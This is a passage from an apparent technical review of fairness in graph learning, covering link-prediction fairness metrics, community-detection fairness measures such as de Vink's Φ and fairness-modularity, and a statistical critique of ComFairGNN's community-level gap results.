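In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) repeated the work and found that the published code did not match the paper. For instance, the code calculated the target from the number of nodes in each group instead of from the kinds of link. Correcting the code and filling in missing details made the competing methods look much better. The table gives NDKL, with the share of real links among the top 1,000 pairs in brackets. DetConstSort is an older method that reorders a ranking to meet quotas.

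| Method | NBA, original | NBA, repeated | Pokec-z, original | Pokec-z, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | 0.06 (0.55) | 0.03 (0.53) | 0.07 (1.00) | 0.03 (1.00) |
| DetConstSort | 0.09 (0.21) | 0.01 (0.75) | 0.23 (0.01) | 0.03 (1.00) |
| MORAL | 0.02 (0.80) | 0.01 (0.75) | 0.04 (0.98) | 0.01 (1.00) |

MORAL still did at least as well as the other methods on NDKL, but NDKL is close to what MORAL optimises, so Oldenburg and colleagues added a second measure. It sums the position weights for each kind of pair and compares the resulting shares with the target once. On Pokec-z, the differences from the target added up to 0.116 for DetConstSort and 0.001 for MORAL, so MORAL's advantage doesn't come only from the choice of measure. However, we can learn little from the repeated experiments about how much accuracy MORAL loses, because all three methods scored 1.00 on a test too easy to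 show a loss.

Even when the code is correct, a ranking can get a low NDKL score while leaving out every pair within a small group. In the Credit network, only 2% of links join two members of the smaller age group, so a ranking without any such pairs would score about 0.02. Fairwalk and DetConstSort scored the same there in the repeated experiments. The score therefore can't show whether either method left these pairs out, but reporting the share of each kind of pair would.

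Dividing people into more groups makes the target harder to meet. Oldenburg and colleagues split the Credit customers into up to ten age groups, which gave up to 55 kinds of pair. Both ranking measures worsened steadily as the number of groups grew, while the dyadic gap barely changed. They also stress that the target only preserves the network's existing mix. If exclusion produced that mix, a recommender with a perfect score reproduces the effects of exclusion without adding to them.

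### Inequality within a group

A ranking can give a group its full share of suggestions while leaving out many of its members. In the example network, 50 suggestions between minority members could all involve the same 11 people, since 11 people form 55 pairs, and the other nine would appear in none of those suggestions.

Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, show that a common kind of GNN tends to favour well-connected people in this way. With Kipf and Welling's weighting of neighbours, and groups that are well connected inside but nearly separate from each other, the expected score of two people in the same group is roughly proportional to

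$$\sqrt{d_u\,d_v}$$

where d is a person's number of links within the group. Someone with 16 such links gets twice the score of someone with four, whoever the other person is. If people act on the suggestions, the popular become more popular. Plain averaging over neighbours may not have this bias.

This becomes a matter of group fairness when a second attribute is associated with having fewer links. In the paper's illustration, men in computer science have an average of three collaborators in their field and women have 1.25. If everyone had the average number for their gender, the formula would give men scores about 55% higher. A dyadic measure based on discipline would miss this because all these links are within one discipline. Subramonian and colleagues instead treat everyone in the discipline as a possible partner and compare the average score of pairs that include a man with the average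 score of pairs that include a woman. Adding this difference to the training loss made the difference smaller on citation, social and credit networks. To use the measure, someone has to know which second attribute to check.

### Whether more cross-group links are desirable

All of these measures depend on a view of what a recommender should do with a segregated network. Li and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues want more links between groups, because a minority that is rarely suggested to outsiders stays isolated and has less chance of gaining influence. For example, Mattos and colleagues cite 2009 research in which some models estimated that white women received 33% fewer job leads on average, and they link this to closed circles of male contacts. This finding is a reason to care about who meets whom, but it does not show that a recommender could close the gap.

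The ICLR Blog Track critique argues that dyadic parity can harm the people it is supposed to help. Many LGBT people and members of ethnic minorities depend on safe spaces online, and suggesting hostile users to them can cause psychological harm and violate their privacy. People who feel isolated where they live may also be looking specifically for others who share their identity. For the language-school user, a recommender that replaced half of her classmates with strangers from the majority would be worse, even if its parity gap were smaller. Fairwalk's results lend some support to this objection. On Instagram, it made suggestions between people of the same race or gender less likely in every group, including minorities.

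The two aims conflict less than the dispute suggests. The table shows three ways to distribute 600 predicted links in the example network.

| Predicted links | Within majority | Within minority | Across groups | A minority member's contacts in her own group | Her contacts in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the existing network | 450 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Same probability for every pair | 416 | 16 | 168 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
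| All minority links kept | 382 | 50 | 168 | 5 | 8.4 |

The second and third rows both have a dyadic parity gap of zero. In the second, a minority member loses two thirds of her contacts in her own group, while in the third she loses none, because all the extra cross-group links replace links within the majority. The second row does better on both statistical parity over pairs of groups and FairWire's penalty. The dyadic gap does not measure links within the minority separately, which makes both the counterexample and the third row possible.

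A list has a fixed length, so a minority user with ten suggestions cannot see more majority members without seeing fewer people from her own group. But majority users' lists can change while hers stays the same. If each majority user saw two minority members among ten suggestions instead of one, each minority member would appear in ten majority lists instead of five. This might bring her job leads without removing any suggestions from her own community. Whether it would is unknown, because the experiments with FairAdj, Fairwalk and MORAL all used recorded links and did not observe how anyone responded to a suggestion. The change also would not remove the danger of hostile contacts, because being shown to more strangers is itself a risk for some people.

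## Measuring how well each community is recovered

A link predictor makes predictions about pairs of people, while a community detection algorithm assigns each person to a group. Researchers define fairness in community detection in two incompatible ways. Some consider an algorithm fair if it finds small, sparse or open communities as well as it finds the rest. Others consider it fair if every community it returns has the same mix of women and men, or of ethnic groups, as the whole network.

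### Matching true and detected communities

De Vink and colleagues developed the main measure of the first kind. It compares an algorithm's output with ground-truth communities, so the first step is to decide which detected community corresponds to which true one. For every pair, they calculate the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of nodes in both communities divided by the number in either:

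$$J(c,p) = \frac{|c \cap p|}{|c \cup p|}$$

The procedure matches the most similar pair of true and detected communities, sets both aside, and repeats until either the true or the detected communities run out. An unmatched true community counts as completely missed and scores zero.

Each true community then gets three scores. Suppose a community has ten members who all know each other, and its match contains five of them and 15 outsiders.

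| Score | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| FCCN | Share of the true community's nodes that are in the match | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| F1 | Twice the shared nodes, divided by the two communities' total size | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| FCCE | Share of the true community's internal links that are in the match | 10/45 = 0.22 |

The 15 outsiders lower F1 but don't affect FCCN (the fraction of correctly classified nodes). FCCE (the fraction of correctly classified edges) is the lowest because an edge counts only if both of its ends are in the match.

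### The group measure Φ

The next step is to see whether the scores rise or fall with a property of the communities, which can be size, density or conductance. De Vink and colleagues rescale the property so that the lowest value in the network is 0 and the highest is 1, then fit a straight line through the scores by least squares. If the line has slope b, the group measure is

$$\Phi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(b)$$

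In the example, FCCN rises with community size at a slope of 0.70, so Φ is 0.39. A positive Φ for size means that the method favours large communities, a negative Φ means that it favours small ones, and zero counts as fair. The formula allows values from −1 to 1, but with only two communities the slope cannot exceed 1, so Φ cannot exceed 0.5.

De Vink and colleagues tested the measure on a network with a majority of 70 nodes and a minority of 40. They started from a perfect result and made nodes from the two communities change places. Working through their rules gives these values:

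| Nodes swapped from each community | FCCN, majority | FCCN, minority | Φ with FCCN | Φ with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 0.44 | 0.78 | −0.20 | 0 |

In the first row, the method misplaces ten members of each community, which is a larger share of the minority. Φ therefore indicates a bias towards the majority even though the number of mistakes is equal. This seems right from the point of view of a minority member, who is more likely to be misplaced.

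The third row has one more swap than the second, and this reverses which community appears better recovered. The majority now resembles the smaller detected community more than the larger one, so the matching switches. The minority's new match is a community of 70 that contains 31 of its 40 members. FCCN doesn't count the 39 other nodes in that community, whereas F1 does and is the same for both communities. De Vink and colleagues recommend F1 when only one score can be used, and note that such extreme cases may be uncommon in practice.

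### What a Φ of zero can hide

A method that recovers every community equally badly can still have a Φ of zero. Suppose an algorithm puts each person in a community of one. A true community of 20 then has an FCCN of 0.05 and one of 100 has 0.01, so Φ for size is −0.03, which is almost perfectly fair. De Vink and colleagues therefore report Φ alongside overall accuracy, mainly normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 1 when the detected and true communities agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

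A straight line fitted to the scores can also hide a failure in the middle of the size range, and accuracy does not help with this problem. If communities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 people score 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the line is flat and Φ is zero, although the algorithm missed the community of 60 entirely. De Vink and colleagues acknowledge that the regression hides individual scores and suggest examining them more closely. Plotting the scores would reveal this failure.

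The rescaling also removes information about how much the communities differ. Φ can be 0.39 whether the largest community is 2 or 200 times the size of the smallest. If all communities are the same size, Φ for size is undefined, as de Vink (2024) points out in *Analyzing the Performance of Community Detection Methods*, a thesis that develops the measure in more detail.

De Vink also considers algorithms that return the wrong number of communities. If an algorithm returns too many, the leftover ones don't affect the scores. If it returns too few, some true communities score zero even if all their members are together inside a larger detected community. The thesis therefore proposes further scores that compare each true community with the entire output, but these also have weaknesses.

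Finally, Φ requires ground truth, so it is unreliable when the labels have little to do with the links.

### Twenty-four methods compared

De Vink and colleagues compared 24 community detection methods on three kinds of synthetic network, where the true communities are known, and on three real networks. They generated ten synthetic networks for each setting.

| Network | Nodes | True communities | Smallest | Largest |
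|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | 10,000 | About 280 | 20 | 98 |
| ABCD | 10,000 | About 265 | 20 | 116 |
| HICH-BA, three large communities | 10,000 | 9 | 27 | 3,039 |
| HICH-BA, one large community | 10,000 | 10 | 42 | 8,965 |
| Books on US politics | 105 | 3 | 13 | 49 |
| College football teams | 115 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Emails at a research centre | 986 | 42 | 1 | 107 |

LFR and ABCD are standard benchmarks with a mixing parameter that controls how many links run between communities. HICH-BA grows a network by adding nodes and links one at a time, with homophily and a preference for linking to popular nodes.

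When only a fifth of the links in LFR networks ran between communities, most methods favoured large communities, but several were both fair and almost perfectly accurate. These included Infomap and Walktrap, which follow random walks through the network, and Significance, which optimises an alternative to modularity. When three fifths of the links ran between communities, no method recovered small communities well. The methods with a Φ near zero for size had very low accuracy, because they failed on communities of every size. At this level of mixing, the more accurate methods were also more biased on conductance, favouring closed communities.

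Louvain, Leiden and other methods that maximise modularity tended instead to favour sparse communities, apparently because they returned too few communities, as expected from the resolution limit. When several true communities are merged into one detected community, the matching tends to pair it with the largest of them, and large communities are often sparse. The smaller ones then have no match and score zero.

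De Vink and colleagues recommend Infomap and Significance for general use. The LFR and ABCD results support that advice, but the HICH-BA results do not. Significance split the HICH-BA networks into more than 3,000 communities when there were only nine or ten, and Infomap also returned too many. With one large community, only seven of the 24 methods had an NMI above 0.4. Stochastic block models did best there, with good accuracy and similar scores for all kinds of community.

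Φ is less informative for that network. After rescaling, the largest community has size 1 and the other nine have sizes below 0.02, so the slope is nearly the largest community's score minus the average score of the other nine. If a method found four of the small communities perfectly and missed five, Φ would reflect only the average of the nine scores.

On the real networks, every method except one based on expectation-maximization favoured larger communities. Although many methods were tested, the data are limited. The political books network has only three communities, with 49, 43 and 13 members, so Φ for size depends mostly on whether a method finds the 13 non-partisan books. In the email network, the smallest department has one employee, too few to form a meaningful community.

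### DeepWalk, node2vec and Fairwalk

Three of the 24 methods, DeepWalk, node2vec and Fairwalk, find communities by clustering node embeddings, for example with k-means. All three received the true number of communities, an advantage over methods that have to infer it.

In the most mixed ABCD networks, these methods recovered communities about equally well regardless of conductance, but how well they did so differed with community size and density. An earlier study, De Vink and Saxena's *Group Fairness Metrics for Community Detection Methods in Social Networks* (2024), found a broader bias on LFR networks, where embedding methods favoured large communities and those with low conductance.

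The even-handedness by conductance is weaker evidence than it sounds. In these ABCD networks, about 60% of every community's link ends go to random places in the network. No community holds much more than 1% of the nodes, so few of these links land back inside, and all the communities should have a conductance close to 0.6. Rescaling then stretches the small remaining differences to the full range from 0 to 1. A flat line across that range does not establish that the methods would treat a closed community and an open one alike. (The paper also reports, somewhat inconsistently, that methods given the number of communities were less fair by conductance on these networks, and that group includes all three embedding methods.)

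Failures related to size and density also overlap here, because density falls as communities grow. With about eight internal links per node, a community of 20 nodes has a density of 0.42 and one of 116 has a density of 0.07. A method that does better on large communities will therefore usually do better on sparse ones too.

Fairwalk did not solve the problem, and it was less accurate than many other methods. This is unsurprising because Fairwalk evens out its steps across sensitive groups, which does not in itself help it find small communities. If the groups were the communities, its walks would weaken the pattern that clustering relies on.

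### Why clustering can miss communities that the vectors preserve

These failures seem to conflict with Chuang and Chaintreau's theory, in which clustering the vectors could recover everyone's community. One reason for the difference is that the theory describes two communities in an infinitely large network. The benchmarks have hundreds of communities with fewer than 40 members on average, and each node has only a few links to its own community. The vectors are therefore much noisier, and many more communities have to fit into the same space.

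But k-means can miss small communities even when the vectors separate them well. Its objective is to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their nearest centres, in which every node counts equally. Suppose a network has one community of 100 nodes and two of ten, and the vectors in each community are normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two small communities' averages are a distance D apart. With three centres, k-means could place one in each community, or place two in the large community and one between the two small ones.

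Sharing a centre increases the total squared distance by

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10 + 10}\,D^2 = 5D^2$$

Splitting the large community down the middle reduces the total by 100 × 2/π, or about 64. Merging the two small communities therefore gives a lower total whenever D is below about 3.6. At a distance of 3.5, a classifier trained on labelled examples could tell the two small communities apart with 96% accuracy, yet the k-means total is lower when they are merged. If these communities had 100 members each, merging them would give a lower total only if D were below about 1.1.

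Vectors can therefore preserve community membership even when clustering fails to recover it. The arithmetic may explain the benchmark results, but de Vink and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by training a classifier on the same vectors, with some of the true communities as labels. If the classifier found the small communities and k-means did not, the clustering step would be at fault, and a better clustering algorithm might be enough to fix the problem.

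### Communities that mirror the population

The rival idea of fairness ignores true communities and looks at who is in each detected one. De Vink describes two such measures, which Manolis and Pitoura proposed for networks with a protected group. Balance fairness is the group's share of a community minus its share of the whole network. If 20% of a network and 35% of a community are in the protected group, the value is 0.15. Modularity fairness concerns connections instead of numbers:

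$$\frac{Q_R - Q_B}{|Q|}$$

Here Q_R measures how well connected the protected group is within the community, Q_B measures the same for everyone else, and Q is the community's modularity. A community can have the right number of minority members and still be unfair on this measure if those members have few links within it.

Panayiotou, Muthukulam Simon and colleagues (2025), in *MOUFLON*, give a reason for wanting mixed communities. Social media platforms recommend content by community, so a community of people with the same background may become a filter bubble. Their algorithm, a variant of Louvain, maximises

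$$\alpha\,Q + (1-\alpha)\,F$$

where Q is modularity, F is a fairness score and α sets the balance between them. It first moves single nodes to raise modularity alone, and then moves whole clusters to raise the combined total.

For two groups, each community's fairness score is based on the ratio of the smaller group to the larger. The score is 1 minus the amount by which this ratio falls short of the ratio expected from the network as a whole, with a maximum of 1. The overall score, F, is the average over communities, weighted by size. Using the expected ratio stops a community from losing points merely because the minority is small, but it also means that segregation barely lowers the score in such networks. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, the expected ratio in a large community is 1/9, so one with no minority members scores 0.89.

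Panayiotou and colleagues found that the score stayed close to 1 however small they made the minority. In those tests, they assigned nodes to groups at random, so a high score was expected. When they instead made every clique consist entirely of one group, the score was still about 0.9, but at least for the smallest minorities, the formula guarantees a score nearly that high.

The single-group cliques also show how the objective affects close-knit minorities. As the minority's share grew, the algorithm tended to merge cliques in pairs to improve the mix of groups. With α = 1, where only modularity counts, it returned each clique as its own community, and the fairness score was zero.

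*Recovering Fairness Directly from Modularity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a second network of the same people, with a link between every two members of the same protected group, and calculates the modularity of the detected communities in that network. The paper proves that this "fairness-modularity" is never negative and is zero exactly when every community has the same mix of groups as the population.

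The FairFN algorithm starts with each node alone and repeatedly merges two communities. At each step, it chooses from the merges that reduce fairness-modularity the one that gives the highest ordinary modularity. On a sample of US census records, the standard version of the algorithm left at least one community without any members of one gender. In FairFN's communities, each gender's share was within about 0.5% (relative) of its share of the population, and modularity fell only from 0.847 to 0.831. But the links in this network join people with similar records, so the result does not show how much modularity would fall in a real social network.

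FairFN was worse than the standard algorithm at recovering the true communities of an LFR network. Wang and colleagues consider this understandable because real communities are often unfair. But in this test they assigned people to the two protected groups at random, so any imbalance in the true communities was due to chance. If a community of 20 contained 12 people from one group, improving its mix would mean moving out people who belonged there or adding people who did not.

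De Vink and colleagues object that communities grow out of how people behave, and that forcing the same mix on all of them may not match real social structure. They see these methods as better suited to tasks that call for equitable groups, such as dividing pupils into classes. In such tasks, a mixed group may be the goal even if its members have never met. But when the aim is to find out which communities exist, requiring them all to have the same composition decides part of the result in advance.

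### Opposite verdicts on one network

Suppose a network of 100 people has three true communities with 60, 30 and 10 members, each made up of one ethnic group. One algorithm returns the whole network as a single community, and another recovers all three exactly.

| Measure | Fair value | Whole network as one | Three true communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ for size, with FCCN | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Φ for size, with F1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
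| MOUFLON's fairness score | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Fairness-modularity | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The matching step pairs the first algorithm's single detected community with the true community of 60, which gets an FCCN of 1, while the other two true communities get 0. Their rescaled sizes are 1, 0.4 and 0, so the slope is 1.05 and Φ is 0.52. The mix is still perfect, because a community that contains everyone always matches the population. The second algorithm makes no mistakes but scores worse than the first on both measures of mixing.

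Wang and colleagues prove that merging two communities with the right proportions gives another with the right proportions, so fairness-modularity alone gives no reason to stop merging. MOUFLON and FairFN rely on ordinary modularity to prevent endless merging, since it is zero when the whole network is one community. Modularity fairness is undefined for the first algorithm because its formula would divide by this zero.

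Φ is more useful here, but only because the matching pairs each detected community with at most one true community. One of the scores in de Vink's thesis that use the entire output adds up the share of a true community's links found in each detected community, weighted by the share of its nodes there. All three true communities would get a perfect 1 on this score, since every link is inside the one large detected community, and Φ would be zero. The corresponding score based on F1 gives a Φ of 0.33, because it penalizes detected communities for including nodes from outside the true community.

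### Developers on GitHub

A third approach treats the detected community as a prediction about each person and calculates a statistical parity gap. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 32,132 GitHub developers, divided into those from developed and developing countries. It compared the gap with that of a graph convolutional network that predicted which developers had more than 35 followers.

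The gap was 12.5% for predicting popularity and 41.9% for community detection. The caption of the results table lists the graph convolutional network for both tasks, but according to the text, Louvain found the communities. The larger gap therefore does not show that the same model was less fair at community detection than at predicting popularity.

With more than two possible outcomes, the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. If developers from developed countries are split 50%, 30% and 20% among three communities and other developers are split 20%, 30% and 50%, the gap is (30 + 0 + 30)/2 = 30 points. Dividing a community can raise the gap but never lower it, so a method that returns many communities is likely to have a larger gap than a yes-or-no classifier.

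A large gap may also mean that the algorithm found the communities correctly. An algorithm that recovered the majority and minority of the example network perfectly would have a gap of 100%. On Pokec-n and Pokec-z, where the sensitive attribute is region, Lu and colleagues found community gaps of 83.2% and 77.7%, compared with 8.5% and 9.1% for predicting people's job field. People often have friends nearby, so we would expect communities to follow regional lines. The gap would matter if, for example, a platform used the communities to decide who sees job advertisements, but it does not measure whether Louvain found one region's communities less accurately than another's.

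Lu and colleagues try to reduce both gaps by adding a small number of links that make a simplified form of community detection depend less on the sensitive attribute. They argue theoretically that if communities are unrelated to the attribute and predictions closely follow communities, the predictions cannot depend strongly on the attribute. This guarantee is loose, because even when community and attribute are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.8 between community and prediction still allows a correlation of 0.6 between prediction and attribute.

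The method worked better for the classifier than for the communities. On GitHub, adding 4% more links reduced the popularity gap from 12.5% to 8.6% and the community gap from 41.9% to 29.0%. On Pokec-n, adding 3% more links reduced the job-field gap from 8.5% to 1.3%, but the community gap only fell from 83.2% to 74.1%.

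## How the choice of groups changes the verdict

Lu and colleagues calculated one gap for each network and task, as most studies of GNN fairness do. The gap can change size or direction, even with the same predictions, if an analyst compares the groups within communities, combines two attributes or has to guess who belongs to which group.

### Opposite gaps that cancel

Suppose the 120 people in the example network live in two towns, and all of them are qualified for the engineering job. The job site shows it to these people:

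| Town | Majority members who see the job | Minority members who see the job | Minority minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | −40 points |
| South | 15 of 50 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | +40 points |
| Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 |

Because everyone is qualified, the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap are the same here. Both are zero for the whole network and 40 points within each town. Although the site favours minority members in the south, a minority member in the north is still less than half as likely to see the job as a majority neighbour.

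### A gap that changes direction

Adding communities together can also reverse a gap. In this example, each group has 110 people, but they are distributed very differently.

| Community | Majority members who see the job | Minority members who see the job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Both | 82 of 110 (75%) | 39 of 110 (35%) |

The minority leads by ten points in each community but trails by 39 points overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Most majority members belong to community A, where most people see the job, and most minority members belong to community B, where few do. If both groups were spread evenly over the two communities, the rates would be 50% for the majority and 60% for the minority. The uneven distribution therefore gives the majority a 49-point advantage, which the minority's ten-point lead within communities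 reduces to 39.

In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) use the well-known case of 1973 admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, as a warning about averages over groups. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie show. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

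Which figure to use in the job example depends on the purpose. The ten-point lead is relevant to whether the site treats members of the same community alike, and the 39-point deficit is relevant to who hears about jobs. The comparison with Berkeley is limited because applicants there chose their departments, whereas people don't choose their detected community. If the site uses communities to decide who sees an advertisement, comparing people only within communities leaves out the step that harms the minority.

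### ComFairGNN and gaps inside communities

Sium and Li (2025), in *ComFairGNN*, looked for such effects in real networks. They computed node2vec vectors, divided the nodes into communities with k-means, and compared the sensitive groups within each community. They used the two Pokec networks, where the groups are regions, and a Facebook network of 1,034 people, where the groups are genders.

They tested a plain graph convolutional network, FairGNN, NIFTY and UGE. UGE tries to learn vectors from a hypothetical network that the sensitive attribute has not influenced. The published paper plots the gaps within communities, but Sium and Li's first version (2024) gives the numbers. The table compares, in percentage points, each method's equal opportunity gap for the whole network with the average size of its gaps in five communities.

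| Method | Pokec-z, whole network | Pokec-z, average community | Pokec-n, whole network | Pokec-n, average community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph convolutional network | 14.4 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| FairGNN | 5.2 | 11.2 | 4.3 | 12.7 |
| NIFTY | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| UGE | 14.3 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 23.0 |
| ComFairGNN | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5.1 |

FairGNN's gap on Pokec-z was larger in four of the five communities than in the whole network, and reached 21 points in one of them. Sium and Li conclude that scores for a whole network hide the unfairness that people experience locally. This happens because of pooling the communities, though Sium and Li attribute it to the absolute values in the formulas. In the example of the two towns, the overall gap is zero with or without absolute values.

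ComFairGNN, their own method, selects training nodes from every community, half from each sensitive group. It prefers nodes whose neighbours nearly all share their label and nodes whose neighbours mostly do not. It then adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{fair} = \big|\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(y=0) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(y=1)\,\big|$$

Each term is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of selected nodes with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Sium and Li aim to bring people with the same label closer together, whichever community they are in.

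However, the loss only makes the two averages equal, and both can be low. Suppose that, for each label, all majority members have one vector and all minority members have another, perpendicular to it. If half of the selected nodes come from each group, both averages are about 0.5 and the loss is almost zero, yet the vectors reveal each node's group. The sensitive attribute affects which nodes the method selects but does not appear in the loss.

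In the experiments, ComFairGNN had the smallest gaps on both Pokec networks. Its accuracy was a point higher than the plain GNN's on Pokec-z (70.3% against 69.3%) and a point lower on Pokec-n. On Facebook, FairGNN matched ComFairGNN's accuracy and had a smaller equal opportunity gap across the whole network (2.2 points against ComFairGNN's 4.0).

The figure of 0.2 points needs some caution. On Pokec-z, the paper gives it as 0.18 with a standard deviation of 1.3 over three runs. Three gaps without minus signs that average 0.18 cannot vary by more than about 0.3. Either the standard deviation is wrong, or the average includes positive and negative gaps that cancelled between runs. (All four standard deviations in that row are identical to FairGNN's, so a copying error is possible.)

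### How large a gap chance can produce

Small communities have noisy gaps even if a model treats both groups equally. If each group's true positive rate is p, and the groups have n₀ and n₁ members with a positive label, the average absolute gap from chance alone is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}$$

If two groups have the same underlying rate of 0.7, the typical gap between their measured rates is about 7 percentage points when each rate is computed from 50 members and about 1 point when it is computed from 2,000. Dividing a network into communities therefore makes the typical gap larger even when there is no local unfairness.

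The first version of Sium and Li's paper lists how many people from each region belong to each community. The counts for Pokec-z add up to 2,564 of the network's 67,796 people, so they presumably cover only the test nodes. The table assumes that half of the people in each group have the positive label and that both true positive rates are 70%.

| Pokec-z community | People from region 0 | People from region 1 | FairGNN's gap | Average gap from chance | 95% range from chance |
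|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 16 | +3 | 13 | ±33 |
| 2 | 26 | 256 | −7 | 11 | ±26 |
| 3 | 28 | 231 | +21 | 10 | ±25 |
| 4 | 1,019 | 393 | −12 | 3 | ±8 |
| 5 | 256 | 46 | +13 | 8 | ±20 |
| All | 1,622 | 942 | −5 | 2 | ±5 |

A fair model would still have an average gap of about 9 points in these communities and 2 points overall by chance. NIFTY's average of 8.7 is therefore no evidence of local unfairness. FairGNN's average of 11.2 is only slightly higher than expected, and its largest gap, 21 points, is within the range expected by chance. In community 1, about eight people from region 1 would have the positive label, so one more correct prediction would raise that group's rate by more than 12 points.

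Community 4 is the exception, because FairGNN's gap there is too large to plausibly be chance. But the accuracies of FairGNN, NIFTY and the plain network in that community all match whole numbers of people out of 175, not out of the listed 1,412. If the community had 175 members in the same proportions, the 95% range would be about ±21 points.

The plain network gives better evidence of gaps in opposite directions. Given the listed sizes, its gaps of −45 points in community 1 and +11 points in community 4 are both larger than chance would normally produce. Its overall gap was −14 points, even though the gap was positive in four of the five communities.

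ComFairGNN's gaps, by contrast, are smaller than chance would usually produce. Under the same assumptions, a model with no real disparity between groups would have gaps this close to zero in all five communities only about one time in 25. The small gaps could be due to luck or to choosing a run or settings based on the gaps in the test data.

ComFairGNN's accuracies also suggest that the community results and the overall results describe different predictions. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the community accuracies, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. But on Pokec-z, the overall accuracy was 70.3%, while every community's was at least 73.0%. On Facebook, the overall accuracy was 85.4%, while no community's was above 81.8%.

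The first version also reports a case of Simpson's paradox. With UGE on Pokec-z, predictions were more accurate for region 0 overall (66.1% against 62.4%) but more accurate for region 1 in four of the five communities. The published version leaves this out, along with the number of people from each region in each community. Chance could explain the result. The overall difference of 3.7 points is within its margin of error of about 3.9 points. If accuracy were equal everywhere, region 1 would still lead in at least four of the five communities 19% of the time.

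Sium and Li are right that a whole-network score can hide local gaps, as the two towns show. Their experiments do not establish how often this happens, because most of the communities are too small and the results lack confidence intervals.

### Communities that come from an embedding

Using node2vec and k-means to define the communities may itself disadvantage minorities. K-means can merge small communities with their neighbours even when their vectors are clearly separate. The audit could then miss a community that is treated unfairly.

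Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of qualified majority members in every community. Among qualified minority members, it correctly classifies 80% of the 80 in one community but only 30% of the 20 in another. If k-means merges the two communities, the minority's rate becomes (64 + 6)/100 = 70%, and the measured gap is zero, which hides the 40-point gap for the 20 people in the second community.

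K-means also starts from random centres, so a second run may find different communities. This seems to have happened in Sium and Li's Facebook experiment. The listed communities have 55, 37 and 65 people, a total of 157. FairGNN's accuracies of 94.83%, 70.00% and 84.06% are impossible for those sizes, but they fit communities of 58, 30 and 69 people, which also total 157 and reproduce FairGNN's overall accuracy exactly. The plain network's accuracies fit communities of 53, 37 and 67, so the methods were apparently compared on slightly different groups of people.

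An analyst can avoid the second problem by finding the communities once and using them for every model. The circularity is harder to remove, but the analyst could repeat the audit with communities from a method that does not use embeddings, or with known groups such as schools or workplaces, and see whether the same people have worse results.

The Pokec communities also show that the minority group can differ between the whole network and a single community. Region 1 is smaller overall, with 942 people compared with 1,622 in region 0, but it outnumbers region 0 by about nine to one in communities 2 and 3. If a study defines the protected group as the smaller one, that group is region 1 in the whole network and region 0 in those two communities. The gaps in those communities also compare typical residents with fewer than 30 people whose friends mostly come from the other region. These people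 may be unusual in ways unrelated to how the model treats their region.

### The number of communities

The verdict also depends on the number of communities. Real local gaps can cancel out when there are too few communities, while too many leave so few people in each that chance produces large gaps. The table assumes that each group has 1,000 people with a positive label, spread evenly over the communities, and that the true positive rate is 70% for everyone.

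| Communities | People with a positive label per group in each | Average gap from chance | Largest gap from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3.7 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 7.3 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 20 | 11.6 points | 36 points |

With 20 communities, a study that reported only the worst one would find a 20-point gap even though the model treats everyone alike. Sium and Li used five communities for each Pokec network and three for Facebook, and did not report how the gaps change with other numbers of communities.

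One remedy is to shuffle the group labels many times among people in the same community who have a positive label. This keeps the communities and predictions fixed but removes any connection between group and prediction. If the real gaps are no larger than those after shuffling, the data give no evidence of local unfairness.

How pairs are grouped can matter as much as how people are grouped. *Reproducibility Study of Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations* (Nijdam et al., 2024) tested Graphair, a method that learns how to alter a network's links and features to make predictions fairer. Graphair balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as other methods when pairs were divided only into within-group and cross-group pairs. It did better than the others when each combination of groups was kept separate, so the choice of division could change which method someone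 picks.

### Combinations of attributes

Equal rates for each attribute do not guarantee equal rates for every combination. Suppose half of each group in the example network are men, and the job site shows the job to these people:

| Group | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 27 of 50 (54%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 50% |
| Minority | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

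The site appears fair by gender and fair by group, but a minority man is much less likely to see the job than anyone else. Buyl and De Bie call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side. The small size of the minority makes the problem harder to notice, because a difference of eight points between majority men and women is enough to offset a difference of 40 points between minority men and women.

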